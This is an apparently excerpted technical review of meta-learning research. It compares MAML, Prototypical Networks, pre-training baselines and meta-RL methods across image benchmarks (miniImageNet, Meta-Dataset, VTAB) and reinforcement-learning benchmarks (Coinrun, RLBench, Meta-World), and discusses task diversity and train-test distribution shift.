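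They scored each rule's diversity by representing every batch of tasks as a vector and computing the squared volume the vectors span. Similar batches span almost no volume. The scores below come from Omniglot and are scaled so that ordinary random sampling scores 1. The accuracies are for MAML on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet.

| Training tasks | Diversity score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same five classes throughout | 0 | 36.7 |
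| One random task per update | 0 | 41.8 |
| One random task per update, repeated to fill the batch | about 0 | 48.2 |
| One batch of tasks, reused throughout | 0 | 48.8 |
| Ordinary random sampling | 1 | 48.9 |
| Extra weight on difficult tasks | 1.7 | 48.3 |
| Most varied classes, by the current model's features | 12.4 | 49.0 |
| Most varied classes, by a fixed model's features | 12.9 | 48.1 |

Raising the diversity score twelvefold had no clear benefit. Reusing one batch of tasks barely hurt performance, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that a model can learn about as well from a tiny fraction of the data as from all of it. However, MAML's accuracy ranges from 36.7% to 48.8% across the sampling rules with a score of zero, so the score misses something that strongly affects MAML's performance.

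That something is probably the number of classes. A batch in this experiment holds 32 tasks of five classes each. Drawn at random, these cover about 59 of the 64 training classes on average:

$$64\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{59}{64}\right)^{32}\right) \approx 59.3.$$

The program also draws fresh images of those classes each time and shuffles their labels. Reusing the batch therefore removes most combinations of classes but hardly any of the images. Only the first rule in the table, which limits training to five classes, removes most of the data. It lowers accuracy by 12 points.

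On Meta-Dataset, a batch held 16 tasks and so at most 80 classes, a much smaller share of those available. Reusing one batch lowered Reptile's accuracy from 86.1% to 72.1% on Omniglot and from 47.8% to 36.7% on birds. MAML's accuracy hardly changed or improved on most parts of Meta-Dataset, but it was below 25% on most of the photo datasets, so it could not fall much further. The claim that limited diversity does no harm holds best where a single batch covers nearly every class.

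Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning*, ran a similar comparison and found no sampling rule that was best everywhere. For MAML, reusing one batch matched random sampling on miniImageNet (49.3% for both) and did slightly worse on Omniglot. They argue that task difficulty matters as well as diversity, and propose a sampler that learns how to weigh difficulty, diversity and task entropy.

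*Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) compared uniform sampling with a rule that gives each family of similar tasks an equal share of training. The rule's effect depended on whether it brought the training mix closer to the test tasks. If the same holds for images, a merged dataset could help a method simply because its training tasks cover more of what the test contains. Miranda and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it for future work.

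### How to isolate diversity

The 2023 comparison varies at least four things along with diversity: the number of classes, the number of images, the difficulty of the tasks and the presence of Omniglot. The diversity coefficient also depends on the network used to measure it. With a ResNet-34, every coefficient falls by roughly 0.02 to 0.04. The two groups of datasets remain separate, but a threshold of 0.146 would now put Omniglot and two of the mergers in the low-diversity group.

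An average is a poor definition of "high" because it depends on which datasets are in the study. For text, *Beyond Scale* (2023) compares a coefficient with two reference values, one from a dataset built to have minimal diversity and one from tokens chosen at random. Similar reference values for images would show whether 0.17 is high or only higher than 0.12.

A deeper problem is that the coefficient compares only the relative importance of a network's weights and ignores overall scale. In the calculation with two quadratic tasks, MAML's advantage came from a difference in steepness, but the cosine distance between those tasks is zero because they have only one parameter. Tasks can differ in many more ways in a large network, but the coefficient could still fail to measure the kind of difference that should in theory favour MAML.

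To isolate diversity, we could take one large collection of photographs, without Omniglot, and build several families of tasks from the same classes. In one family, each task would draw its five classes from a single category, such as dogs or vehicles, so the tasks would differ greatly from one another. In another, each task would mix categories, so all the tasks would look alike. Intermediate families would contain both kinds of task in different proportions. The pre-training baseline pools all the images, so one pre-trained network would serve for every family, and only MAML would need retraining.

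Tasks within a single category would be harder, so the experimenters would have to select tasks on which some independent classifier does equally well across families. They would also need many more test tasks, about 5,000 per method, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference if accuracy varies by 18 points from task to task, as it does on the merged datasets. They would need several training runs as well, to allow for the random seed. If diversity does favour MAML, its lead over pre-training should then grow steadily with the share of single-category tasks, for both full and first-order MAML.

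## FEMNIST, Zappos and Meta-Dataset: how test tasks relate to training tasks

The diversity coefficient measures how much a benchmark's tasks differ from one another, but not how far its test tasks are from its training tasks. That distance can change both a method's score and which method performs best. Setlur and colleagues distinguish in-distribution evaluation, where the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, from out-of-distribution evaluation, where they come from a different one.

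### Splitting classes does not split tasks

miniImageNet can look like an in-distribution benchmark, because chance decides which of its 100 classes go to training and which to testing. When researchers split images at random for ordinary training, both parts do come from one distribution. In meta-learning, however, the examples are tasks, and a random split of classes isn't a random split of tasks.

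Suppose a program drew 5-way tasks from all 100 classes and then divided the tasks at random. Only about 10% of them would consist entirely of the 64 training classes, and about 0.02% entirely of the 20 test classes. Most would mix classes that miniImageNet keeps apart. Setlur and colleagues prove that if $L$ classes are equally common, the chance that $N$ training tasks and $N$ test tasks of $n$ classes each have no class in common is at most

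$$4\left(1 - \frac{n}{L}\right)^N.$$

For 600 training tasks, 600 test tasks and 100 classes, this is about $2 \times 10^{-13}$. Yet the training and test tasks in miniImageNet share no classes.

miniImageNet tests out of distribution, although much of the theory of meta-learning assumes a single distribution. Its tasks must come from two distributions, one over ordered sets of five training classes and the other over ordered sets of five test classes. If the 100 classes were instead a small sample from a much larger pool, the lack of overlap between training and test classes would be less surprising, but the 60,000 tasks of a typical training run would then contain far more than 64 classes.

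### FEMNIST and Zappos

To test in distribution, Setlur and colleagues used two datasets that allow a random split of tasks. FEMNIST contains characters handwritten by about 3,500 people. Each writer is one task, in which the model must recognise that person's characters after seeing one example of each. They randomly assigned 2,509 writers to training, 538 to validation and 538 to testing.

Zappos contains about 50,000 photographs of shoes, labelled with attributes such as "high heel" or "zipper". Each task uses two of 36 attributes, and the model has to separate shoes that have both from shoes that don't. The same rule generates the training and test tasks. Some test pairs don't appear in training (16 when there are 1,000 training tasks, and 269 when there are 50), but the evaluation is still in-distribution because any pair could have come up in training.

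The table gives accuracy in per cent for four meta-learning methods. Two are versions of MetaOptNet, one with its usual support vector machine (SVM) and one with ridge regression. The FEMNIST results are 1-shot and the rest are 5-shot. In the column for new attributes, the training tasks use the same 36 attributes as before and the test tasks use 30 others.

| Method | FEMNIST | Zappos, 1,000 training tasks | Zappos, 50 training tasks | Zappos, new attributes | miniImageNet |
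|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | 94.7 | 86.6 | 77.7 | 74.7 | 76.2 |
| MetaOptNet, ridge | 94.7 | 85.6 | 74.8 | 73.5 | 77.2 |
| MetaOptNet, SVM | 94.2 | 85.1 | 74.1 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| First-order MAML | – | 80.1 | 69.9 | 68.1 | 76.0 |

Prototypical Networks lead on FEMNIST and Zappos but come third of four on miniImageNet, where the order of the top three methods is reversed. Their lead on FEMNIST is weak evidence, since the three methods score within half a point of one another and each score has a margin of error of about 0.4. On Zappos they clearly beat the SVM, by 1.5 points with 1,000 training tasks and 3.6 with 50. MAML comes last wherever it ran, but it couldn't run on FEMNIST because the number of characters varies between writers and MAML's last layer has a fixed size.

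These datasets differ in much more than the relation between training and test tasks, so the reversal could have another cause. The Zappos results support this possibility, because moving to unfamiliar attributes lowered every method's accuracy by about 12 points compared with 1,000-task training but did not change the ranking, and Prototypical Networks still came first.

A more direct test uses a single dataset. Setlur and colleagues found about 700 unused ImageNet images for each of miniImageNet's 64 training classes and built new test tasks from them. On these in-distribution tasks, the four methods ranked as they had on Zappos. The ranking was also the same on modified versions of CIFAR-FS, FC100 and tieredImageNet. On miniImageNet, at least, replacing the training classes with new ones at test time was enough to reverse the order.

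The comparison also included two pre-training baselines, one of which adds a short stage of meta-training. On miniImageNet and tieredImageNet, both beat every meta-learning method on new classes, but neither matched the best meta-learning method on new tasks from the training classes. The advantage of pre-training therefore seems to depend on the classes being new. However, both baselines assign an image to the class whose average features are closest to its own. A pre-trained network has an output for each of the 64 training classes, and a baseline that used those outputs might do much better on those classes.

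Some training choices also raise accuracy on one kind of test and lower it on the other. Snell, Swersky and Zemel introduced Prototypical Networks in 2017 and proposed training them with more classes per task than the test tasks have. Setlur and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on new classes but lowered it on the training classes. Always using the same support images for each training class, which makes the training tasks less varied, had the same effect. First-order MAML did better on the training classes with a higher learning rate and on new classes with a lower one.

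### Choosing a model without seeing the test tasks

Researchers save a copy of a network after each stage of training and usually test the copy with the highest accuracy on validation tasks. On miniImageNet, those tasks use classes that appear in neither the training tasks nor the test tasks, so they come from a different distribution than the test tasks.

Setlur and colleagues tracked Prototypical Networks during a training run on 64-way tasks. After the thirtieth epoch (an epoch was 1,000 updates), test accuracy began to fall while validation accuracy did not. Among copies of the model saved after that point, the rankings by validation and test accuracy had a correlation of −0.12. On FC100, the copy chosen by validation accuracy was 0.7 to 1.2 points less accurate than the best available copy, depending on the method, a gap at least as large as many published improvements.

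Accuracy on fresh tasks from the training classes can also be used to choose which copy of a model to keep, but it isn't reliably better than validation accuracy. For Prototypical Networks on tieredImageNet, this method selected the best copy, at 80.5%, compared with 80.1% using validation accuracy. For the SVM method on CIFAR-FS, it selected a copy at 80.5%, compared with 82.7% using validation accuracy. In-distribution benchmarks largely avoid this selection problem because their validation tasks come from the test distribution.

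### Twenty test classes

miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS and FC100 each have only 20 test classes. A researcher can draw thousands of tasks from them and report a very small margin of error, but that margin doesn't cover the choice of classes. When Setlur and colleagues tested one network on 100 random sets of 20 unused ImageNet classes, its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

Two methods tested on the same 20 classes share some of that variation, so the measured difference between them is more stable, but often still too unstable to rely on. The researchers chose two networks whose true accuracies over a pool of 120 classes differed by half a point. On 15% of the random sets of 20, the worse network scored higher. On another 25%, the better network's measured lead was more than twice its true size. With a pool of 552 classes and a true difference of a full point, the worse network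 still scored higher 10% of the time.

Using more test classes largely solves this. With 160 test classes instead of 20, none of the 100 sets reversed a half-point difference. Using more training classes also helps. With 351 training classes and 20 test classes, 9% of the sets gave the wrong order.

Most of the close results between MAML and pre-training on miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS are therefore more uncertain than their reported intervals indicate. The same applies to the miniImageNet column in the table above. The SVM's 1.5-point lead over Prototypical Networks is more likely than not to hold on other classes, but MAML is only 0.3 points behind Prototypical Networks, so third and fourth place could easily swap.

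### Training on other classes or on other datasets

miniImageNet's test tasks are out of distribution by Setlur and colleagues' definition. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026) object in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* that these tasks are still too close to the training tasks, because both use similar colour photographs from one collection, even though the classes differ. Someone who needs few-shot learning for a rare script or an unusual medical image is unlikely to have thousands of similar labelled images from other classes.

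To measure how much this matters, they used eight datasets: miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS, Omniglot, musical notation, medical scans, and Greek, Egyptian and Korean writing. They compared three starting points for each set of test tasks:

- a network with no earlier training
- a network trained on other classes of the same dataset
- a network trained on one of the other seven datasets

They call this earlier training "pre-training", but it consists of 4,000 few-shot tasks, so it is what we call meta-training here. They tested Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks and Relation Networks, which all classify a query image by comparing its features with those of the support images. They didn't test MAML or the pre-training baseline, so the results don't show whether either loses more when the dataset changes.

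Compared with no earlier training, training on other classes of the same dataset raised accuracy by 33.41 points on average, and training on a different dataset raised it by 23.75 points. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues treat the 9.66-point difference as the amount by which standard benchmarks overstate few-shot performance.

The datasets vary widely around that average. The difference was only 2.02 points on miniImageNet and 2.98 on CIFAR-FS, so if all eight datasets count equally, the other six must average about 12 points. This may be partly because miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS both supply natural photographs and can substitute for each other, while nothing else in the collection resembles a medical scan. The bias seems to be small for the two benchmarks on which researchers have most often compared MAML with pre-training.

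The 9.66 points also reflect the source's size and variety as well as its domain. Omniglot has 1,623 classes, while the medical dataset has 11. The figure for other datasets also averages over good and bad sources. On 20-way 5-shot Omniglot tasks, training on Omniglot gave 61.7% and training on other datasets gave between 45.5% and 72.6%, so at least one other dataset was a better source than Omniglot's own training characters.

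The accuracies are also low. Snell and colleagues reported 98.9% for Prototypical Networks on 20-way 5-shot Omniglot, whereas the three methods here average 61.7%. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues rescaled all images to 40 by 40 pixels and warn that their scores may not be comparable with those of other studies. The short training may also contribute to the low accuracies, and the domain effect could be much larger or smaller in fully trained networks.

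Their adaptation results are more informative about what an initialisation contains. In a further stage, they fine-tuned the whole network on thousands of small tasks resampled from the new task's support images. When the network had been trained on a different dataset from the test tasks, this fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.8 points with one example per class, 9.1 with five and 10.2 with ten. When it had been trained on the same dataset, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.5 points with one example and raised it by 3.2 with ten. Raghu and colleagues had found that MAML's features hardly need to change on miniImageNet. These results suggest that this was because the test images resembled the training images, and that features need to change more when the images differ.

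The best source outperformed the worst by 11.2 points on average. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues combined many measures of similarity between datasets into one score, which had a correlation of 0.75 with the gain in accuracy. Sources chosen by this score did worse than the best source by a median of 1.37 points. They appear to have selected the score using the same pairs of datasets they used to evaluate it, so it may do worse on a new dataset.

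### Tasks from many datasets

*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) combines ten image datasets into a benchmark in which the distance between training and test tasks varies. Miranda and colleagues counted it as highly diverse. Eight of the datasets have their classes split between training, validation and testing, at roughly 70, 15 and 15%. The other two, traffic signs and the everyday scenes of MSCOCO, supply only test tasks.

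A program builds each task as follows:

1. Choose one dataset at random. All the classes in a task come from it.
2. Choose between 5 and 50 classes. For Omniglot they come from one alphabet, and for ImageNet from one branch of its tree of categories, so that some tasks separate close relatives and others separate very different things.
3. Set aside up to ten query images per class.
4. Choose a support set of at most 500 images, with more for classes that are common in the dataset and at least one for each.

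The ImageNet classes are not split at random either. All the carnivores go to validation and all the devices to testing, which makes the test classes less like the training classes.

Triantafillou and colleagues trained each method twice, once on ImageNet alone and once on all eight training datasets. The test tasks stayed the same, so comparing the two runs shows what happens when training includes a test task's own dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent for first-order MAML and for a pre-training baseline with fine-tuning.

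| Test dataset | Pre-training, ImageNet only | MAML, ImageNet only | Pre-training, all eight | MAML, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 60.9 | 55.6 | 71.1 | 83.9 |
| Quick Draw (sketches) | 42.6 | 44.0 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| Aircraft | 68.7 | 56.2 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Birds | 57.3 | 63.6 | 59.8 | 62.4 |
| Traffic signs (never in training) | 66.8 | 50.9 | 66.7 | 42.9 |
| MSCOCO (never in training) | 34.9 | 35.3 | 35.2 | 29.4 |

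On Omniglot, MAML was 5 points behind pre-training when both were trained on ImageNet alone, and 13 points ahead when both were trained on all eight datasets. MAML also moved from behind to ahead on aircraft. On the two datasets that never supplied training tasks, the extra training data made MAML's results worse and left those of pre-training about the same. This fits the view of Huisman and colleagues that MAML specialises in tasks like those it trained on.

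On birds, textures and flowers, however, adding the dataset to training shifted the comparison a few points in favour of pre-training. ImageNet already covers photographs of this kind, so there was less to gain from adding them. The two methods also mixed the training data differently. MAML drew tasks from the eight datasets equally often, while the baseline learned to classify all their classes at once, so ImageNet's 712 training classes presumably had more weight than the aircraft classes.

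Triantafillou and colleagues isolated the effect of meta-training by applying three meta-learners' rules for classifying new images to networks with ordinary training. Meta-training usually gave a small benefit when all training used ImageNet, but when training used all eight datasets, the benefit often disappeared and meta-training sometimes made results worse. The best method overall was Proto-MAML, which runs first-order MAML but sets the last layer for each task from the average features of each class. That change alone put it well ahead of ordinary first-order MAML. MAML's scores rose considerably shortly before publication, after the researchers tried a larger inner step size, so the table partly reflects how well each method was tuned.

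### Large-scale transfer on Meta-Dataset and VTAB

The networks in these comparisons were small by the standards of ordinary image classification. *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (Dumoulin et al., 2021) added a much larger pre-trained network and a second benchmark, the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), which comes from research on fine-tuning large networks. VTAB has 19 tasks, each with 1,000 labelled images. Some tasks use natural photographs, some use satellite or medical images, and some require a network to count objects or judge distances and angles.

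The combined benchmark uses ImageNet only for training and drops one duplicate dataset from each of the two original benchmarks, leaving eight test datasets from Meta-Dataset and 18 VTAB tasks. The large network was Big Transfer (BiT), which pre-trains on up to 300 million images from Google's internal JFT collection and then fine-tunes on each task. The methods compared with it included Proto-MAML and CrossTransformers, a meta-learner that compares parts of images. They also included SUR, which trains a separate classifier on each training dataset and chooses how to combine their features for each new task. The last two columns give average accuracy in per cent.

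| Method | Network | Training data | Image width in pixels | Meta-Dataset | VTAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | ResNet-101, triple width | JFT | 224 | 79.4 | 70.6 |
| BiT | ResNet-101, triple width | ImageNet | 224 | 75.1 | 68.0 |
| BiT | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 126 | 68.0 | 62.9 |
| CrossTransformers | ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 224 | 71.6 | 50.5 |
| SUR | Seven ResNet-18s | Seven datasets | 84 | 71.0 | 42.9 |
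| Proto-MAML | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 126 | 57.1 | 46.3 |
| Proto-MAML | ResNet-18 | Seven datasets | 126 | 64.2 | 45.0 |

The largest BiT model came first on both Meta-Dataset and VTAB, but it also had the largest network and by far the most data. With a ResNet-18 and smaller images, BiT fell behind CrossTransformers and SUR on Meta-Dataset but stayed at least 12 points ahead of both on VTAB. So for networks of modest size, the ranking depends on which benchmark supplies the test tasks.

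Training Proto-MAML on seven datasets instead of one raised its Meta-Dataset accuracy by seven points and lowered its VTAB accuracy slightly. Most of the gain came on the datasets added to training. The meta-learners may therefore do badly on VTAB because its tasks are unlike any they trained on.

Differences in tuning could also explain some of the gap on VTAB. Dumoulin and colleagues chose the meta-learners' settings on Meta-Dataset's validation tasks, but chose BiT's settings for VTAB on images held back from the VTAB tasks. BiT also took thousands of fine-tuning steps on VTAB, while Proto-MAML took ten. A network can use many more steps with 1,000 labelled images than with five. When they gave Proto-MAML 100 steps and a different step size, it improved on both Meta-Dataset and VTAB, so the VTAB gap can't all be due to the starting points.

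Scale didn't help everywhere. On Omniglot, the large JFT model reached 76.5%, below both SUR (92.8%), which had trained on other Omniglot characters, and CrossTransformers (84.6%), which hadn't. On traffic signs, BiT's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.1% when the training data grew from ImageNet to JFT, though each figure has a margin of error of about five points. A plain ResNet-18 fine-tuned with different settings reached about 85% on the same signs.

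Dumoulin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on three versions of JFT, changing how the training data related to the test data while keeping the method and network the same. Removing every image that also appeared in the test datasets made no difference. Removing all classes related to aircraft, birds and fungi, which made up about 3% of the images, lowered accuracy on aircraft from 87.1% to 73.1% and on birds from 92.5% to 79.2%. Accuracy on fungi fell by only about one point, and results on the other five datasets hardly changed. Much of the huge training set's advantage on aircraft and birds therefore came from the small part of it that covered those subjects.

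Later work reduced some of the inequality in scale. *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021) presents a way to train meta-learners on larger images with a normal amount of memory. This raised the accuracy of one meta-learner, Simple CNAPs, from 68.4% to 73.9% on Meta-Dataset and from 44.7% to 51.4% on VTAB. It then outperformed a ResNet-18 version of BiT on Meta-Dataset, where BiT scored 71.5%, but was still 13 points behind on VTAB. The gap was only 3 points on VTAB's natural photographs, but 22 points on its tasks about counts, distances and angles, which are the least like the object categories in the training data.

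Researchers have since extended Meta-Dataset, and it has become harder to tell which test tasks are unfamiliar. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) describes a version with 13 datasets, eight for training and five only for testing. *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification* (2025) tests on 17 datasets and leaves out ImageNet, because most of the pretrained networks that researchers now start from were trained on all 1,000 of its classes. The JFT experiment suggests that test tasks can be familiar even without any shared images, if a large training collection covers the subject of the test dataset.

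### Similar tasks or varied tasks

If familiarity matters this much, varied training tasks may help mainly by making it more likely that some resemble the test tasks. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* tests this on earthquake recordings. Each task is to decide whether a five-second recording contains a seismic event or only noise. The researchers created 243 tasks, one for each combination of source and ground conditions, by adding simulated events to real noise. A second test set contains 35 tasks from real earthquakes. An event means the same thing in every task, so one fixed function could in principle solve them all, and pooled training doesn't have the disadvantage it had on sine waves.

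They measured the similarity of two tasks by training a network on each and comparing how the two networks represent the same data. Networks transferred better between tasks that were similar by this measure. They then grouped the simulated tasks by similarity and kept one large branch of 102 for testing, so that the test tasks would differ from the training tasks.

Reptile and first-order MAML adapted faster than ordinary training followed by fine-tuning, and they were more accurate when the network was small or data were scarce. With large networks and plenty of data, the three methods performed about equally well. On the real earthquakes, the two meta-learners matched or outperformed ordinary training in nearly every setting. But when the simulated training data were plentiful, a network trained from scratch on the new task's examples outperformed all three. The researchers suspect that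 long training on simulated events made the networks harder to adapt to very different data.

Sampling equally from each branch of similar training tasks, instead of uniformly across all tasks, lowered accuracy on the simulated test tasks, where it shifted training towards tasks less like the test tasks. It raised accuracy on the real earthquakes, where it shifted training towards tasks more like them. The similarity between training and test tasks therefore predicted the direction of both changes, while the diversity of the training tasks predicted only one.

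Two changes in opposite directions are weak evidence for a general rule, and the study varied the amount of data per task but not the number of tasks. Its similarity measure is also incomplete. The real earthquakes scored as moderately similar to the simulated ones, yet networks needed many more fine-tuning steps to adapt to the real ones.

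## Games and robot arms: variations of a task against new tasks

The tasks in the earthquake study all involved detecting the same kind of event under different ground conditions. Many reinforcement learning benchmarks have a similar form. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives observations, chooses actions and collects rewards, and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns more reward. It practises in episodes, each starting the task afresh. The agent is given no labelled examples, so its support set is the experience it gathers on the new task, and adaptation depends partly on how well it explores.

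Researchers typically test meta-learning in reinforcement learning by training a simulated robot to run in some directions, or at some levels of ground friction, and then testing it on others. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, call these variations of one task. They count a task as new only if it is a different game or a different manipulation, such as lifting a block after training on picking up cups. They suspected that this distinction explained why simple pre-training had caught up with meta-learning on images but was not known to have done so in reinforcement learning. Image benchmarks test on new classes, while reinforcement learning benchmarks mostly test on variations, which are easier. They acknowledge, though, that Gao and Sener had already found pooled training competitive on variations.

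### Three meta-learners and a baseline

Mandi and colleagues compared three meta-learning methods with multi-task training followed by fine-tuning, which is the pre-training baseline for this setting.

Reptile, which Nichol and colleagues introduced, moves the initialisation part of the way towards the parameters it reaches after $k$ ordinary updates on one training task:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\theta^{(k)} - \theta).$$

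On a new task, the agent continues with ordinary gradient updates from $\theta$.

RL² uses a recurrent network, whose hidden state carries information from one step to the next. The network receives its past observations, actions and rewards, and keeps its hidden state across several episodes of the same task. Because training maximises the total reward over all these episodes, the network can learn to explore early and use what it finds later. On a new task, the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes.

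PEARL trains a separate encoder that turns a batch of recent experience into a short list of numbers, called the context, which the policy takes as an extra input. On a new task, the agent gathers experience and recomputes the context, again without changing the weights.

Multi-task training trains one policy on all the training tasks together, without an input that identifies the current task. Fine-tuning then updates the policy's weights on the new task with the same algorithm.

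### Results on Coinrun, RLBench and Atari

In the game Coinrun, the agent has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. Each level has its own layout or colours. Mandi and colleagues trained agents on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels for 100 million steps, then let them adapt to each of 20 new levels for 2 million steps. Fine-tuning the multi-task agent gave the fastest learning and the highest final reward with all three training sets. Reptile improved on the new levels but remained behind the fine-tuned agent, and RL² did not improve at all.

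The average rewards on the training levels help to interpret this. Each figure comes from a single agent.

| Training levels | Multi-task | Reptile | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 10,000 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

With 1,000 or more levels, Reptile learned its training levels much less well than the baseline did, so poor training may explain its weaker adaptation. The 100-level comparison is fairer to Reptile, but the baseline still adapted better. RL² had the highest training reward with 10,000 levels, so poor training doesn't explain why it failed to improve there.

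The amount of practice may explain part of this result. The agents collected 65,536 steps of experience per round of updates, so 2 million steps allowed about 30 rounds of fine-tuning. RL² can't use that much experience in the same way, because its weights never change.

RLBench is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm that uses camera images and receives a reward only when it succeeds. Mandi and colleagues chose 11 tasks and made five splits. In each split, they held out one task and trained on the other ten, with five demonstrations per training task. With no demonstrations of the held-out task, fine-tuning did as well as Reptile and much better than PEARL or training from scratch. One or two demonstrations helped agents trained from scratch more than those with earlier training.

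The held-out tasks were not equally new to the agent, because training can teach the skill a task needs without including the task itself. Before any fine-tuning, the multi-task agent succeeded in 63% of attempts at pushing a button, about the same as its 61% average on the ten training tasks. It picked up a cup in 36% of attempts and turned on a lamp in 3%, and it never lifted a block or took the lid off a saucepan.

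A further experiment on three held-out tasks gives some idea of what the initialisation contained. The policy first chooses a region in a coarse three-dimensional grid, then zooms in to choose a precise position. Fine-tuning only the precise stage worked almost as well as fine-tuning both. Mandi and colleagues infer that the coarse stage had learned which objects to interact with during multi-task training, and that the policy mainly still had to learn how to handle them.

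In the Atari experiments, agents trained on up to ten video games and were then tested on five others, with 100,000 steps to adapt to each. PEARL did not improve. Results for Reptile and multi-task fine-tuning varied widely between games, and training from scratch was competitive overall. After training on ten games, for example, Reptile beat training from scratch on *Assault* but did worse on *Ms Pacman* and *Beam Rider*. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, define negative transfer as doing worse than training from scratch with the same budget on the new task.

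The Atari results therefore provide little evidence about which initialisation is better, because none of them helped reliably. The earlier training was also short, at one million steps. If split equally among the ten games, that is about 100,000 steps per game, no more than the agent then received on each test game.

Mandi and colleagues conclude that multi-task training with fine-tuning performs at least as well as meta-learning. The evidence is strongest on Coinrun and RLBench, but no benchmark included all the methods. They tested RL² only on Coinrun because it needs fresh experience for each update, while their algorithms for the other benchmarks reuse stored experience. They left PEARL out of Coinrun because it reuses stored experience, while their algorithm for Coinrun needs fresh experience.

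### When one observation identifies the task

The study assumes that an agent can tell which task it faces from a single observation. *Pong* and *Breakout* look different from the first frame. One fixed policy can therefore solve all the training tasks, so they are not mutually exclusive. By contrast, a robot that must run forward starts with the same observation as one that must run backward, and it can find out which way to run only by acting and seeing the reward.

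PEARL and RL² are designed to infer hidden information of this kind. If they can recognise every task at sight, training does little to teach them to make that inference. Mandi and colleagues suggest this explanation for PEARL's results on RLBench, where it started at about the same level as the other trained agents and then stayed there.

PEARL may also have failed because its weights were frozen. When Mandi and colleagues fine-tuned the PEARL agent on three of the Atari test games, it did about as well as the fine-tuned multi-task and Reptile agents, so its starting point was apparently no worse than theirs. Comparing PEARL and RL² with the fine-tuned agents therefore mixes the effect of the training method with the effect of updating weights on the new task. Only the comparison between Reptile and multi-task training isolates the starting point, since both then use the same updates. Multi-task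 training did better on Coinrun, and the two were roughly tied on RLBench.

As a check, Mandi and colleagues also trained the methods on ten variations of the button task that differed in button colour, and tested them on five more. This time every method, including PEARL, succeeded on the new colours without adapting. A fixed policy was therefore sufficient, so the check doesn't show whether PEARL can infer a hidden goal.

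The results support only the conclusion that meta-learning adds little to multi-task training when tasks are recognisable and the agent has a long time to practise. Testing whether this holds for new tasks in general requires a benchmark that varies newness and hidden information separately.

Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, could provide this. Its ML1 benchmark varies the goal position within a single task, while ML10 and ML45 train on 10 or 45 tasks and test on five others. Each observation is a list of 39 numbers ending with the goal's coordinates. Experimenters can replace those coordinates with zeros, so they could run both ML1 and ML10 with the goal visible and with it hidden.

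Every method should also be allowed to fine-tune, and the experimenters should measure success both after a few episodes and after long practice. If multi-task fine-tuning does as well as the meta-learning methods on new tasks with hidden goals, that supports the broad conclusion. If PEARL and RL² do better only when the goal is hidden, the visibility of the tasks probably explains the 2022 results.

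### Recent results with hidden goals and new tasks

*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test. Its agent's memory is a small model that takes a gradient step on each new piece of experience during an episode. Switching these steps off made little difference on the new tasks of ML10, where the goal was visible. On an ML1 task in which the arm has to push an object to a hidden goal, it sharply reduced success in the first episode, and success was still lower after 25 episodes. For this method, the need to adapt within an episode depended more on hidden information than on whether the task was new. However, the experiment concerns one component of one agent and has no multi-task fine-tuning baseline.

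The full agent succeeded in more than half of its attempts on the ML10 and ML45 test tasks. This figure is hard to compare with others because the standard meta-learning version of Meta-World hides the goal, as McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meta-World+*.

With the benchmark's newer reward functions, McLean and colleagues found modest success rates for both MAML and RL² on ML10 and ML45, with no statistical difference between them over ten random seeds. With the original reward functions, RL² did much worse, probably because it takes the raw reward as an input and those rewards could reach about 1,200 per step instead of 10. The scale of the rewards can thus change which method appears better. MAML scored about the same whether it trained on 10, 25 or 45 tasks.

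*Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) ranks seven methods on the five ML10 test tasks over the course of training. MAML had the best average rank, 2.25. RL² averaged 3.10, and the five newer methods ranged from 2.50 to 3.94. This fits the pattern in the Atari experiment with PEARL, since MAML updates its weights on a new task and RL² doesn't. Mandi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning beat both MAML and RL² on Meta-World.

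Much recent work instead uses in-context reinforcement learning, in which a large model adapts by reading its own history, as RL² does, while its weights stay fixed. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on 209 tasks from ten domains. On Meta-World tasks seen in training, but with new goal positions, it reached 85% of a specialist agent's score, on a scale where random actions score zero. On ML45's unseen tasks, it did noticeably better with demonstrations than without them. In eight of the ten domains, however, demonstrations of unseen tasks made little difference.

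In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and Blackjack. They then tested it on mazes and Mastermind, which were new to the model and partly hidden from it. In Mastermind, a player works out a secret sequence from feedback on each guess. The model had three attempts at each maze or sequence and could read the record of its earlier attempts. Meta-training rewarded success over all three attempts, while the baseline used ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts at the same five training games. The table gives the success rate on the third attempt.

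| Test game | Original model | Ordinary training | Meta-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Mastermind | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
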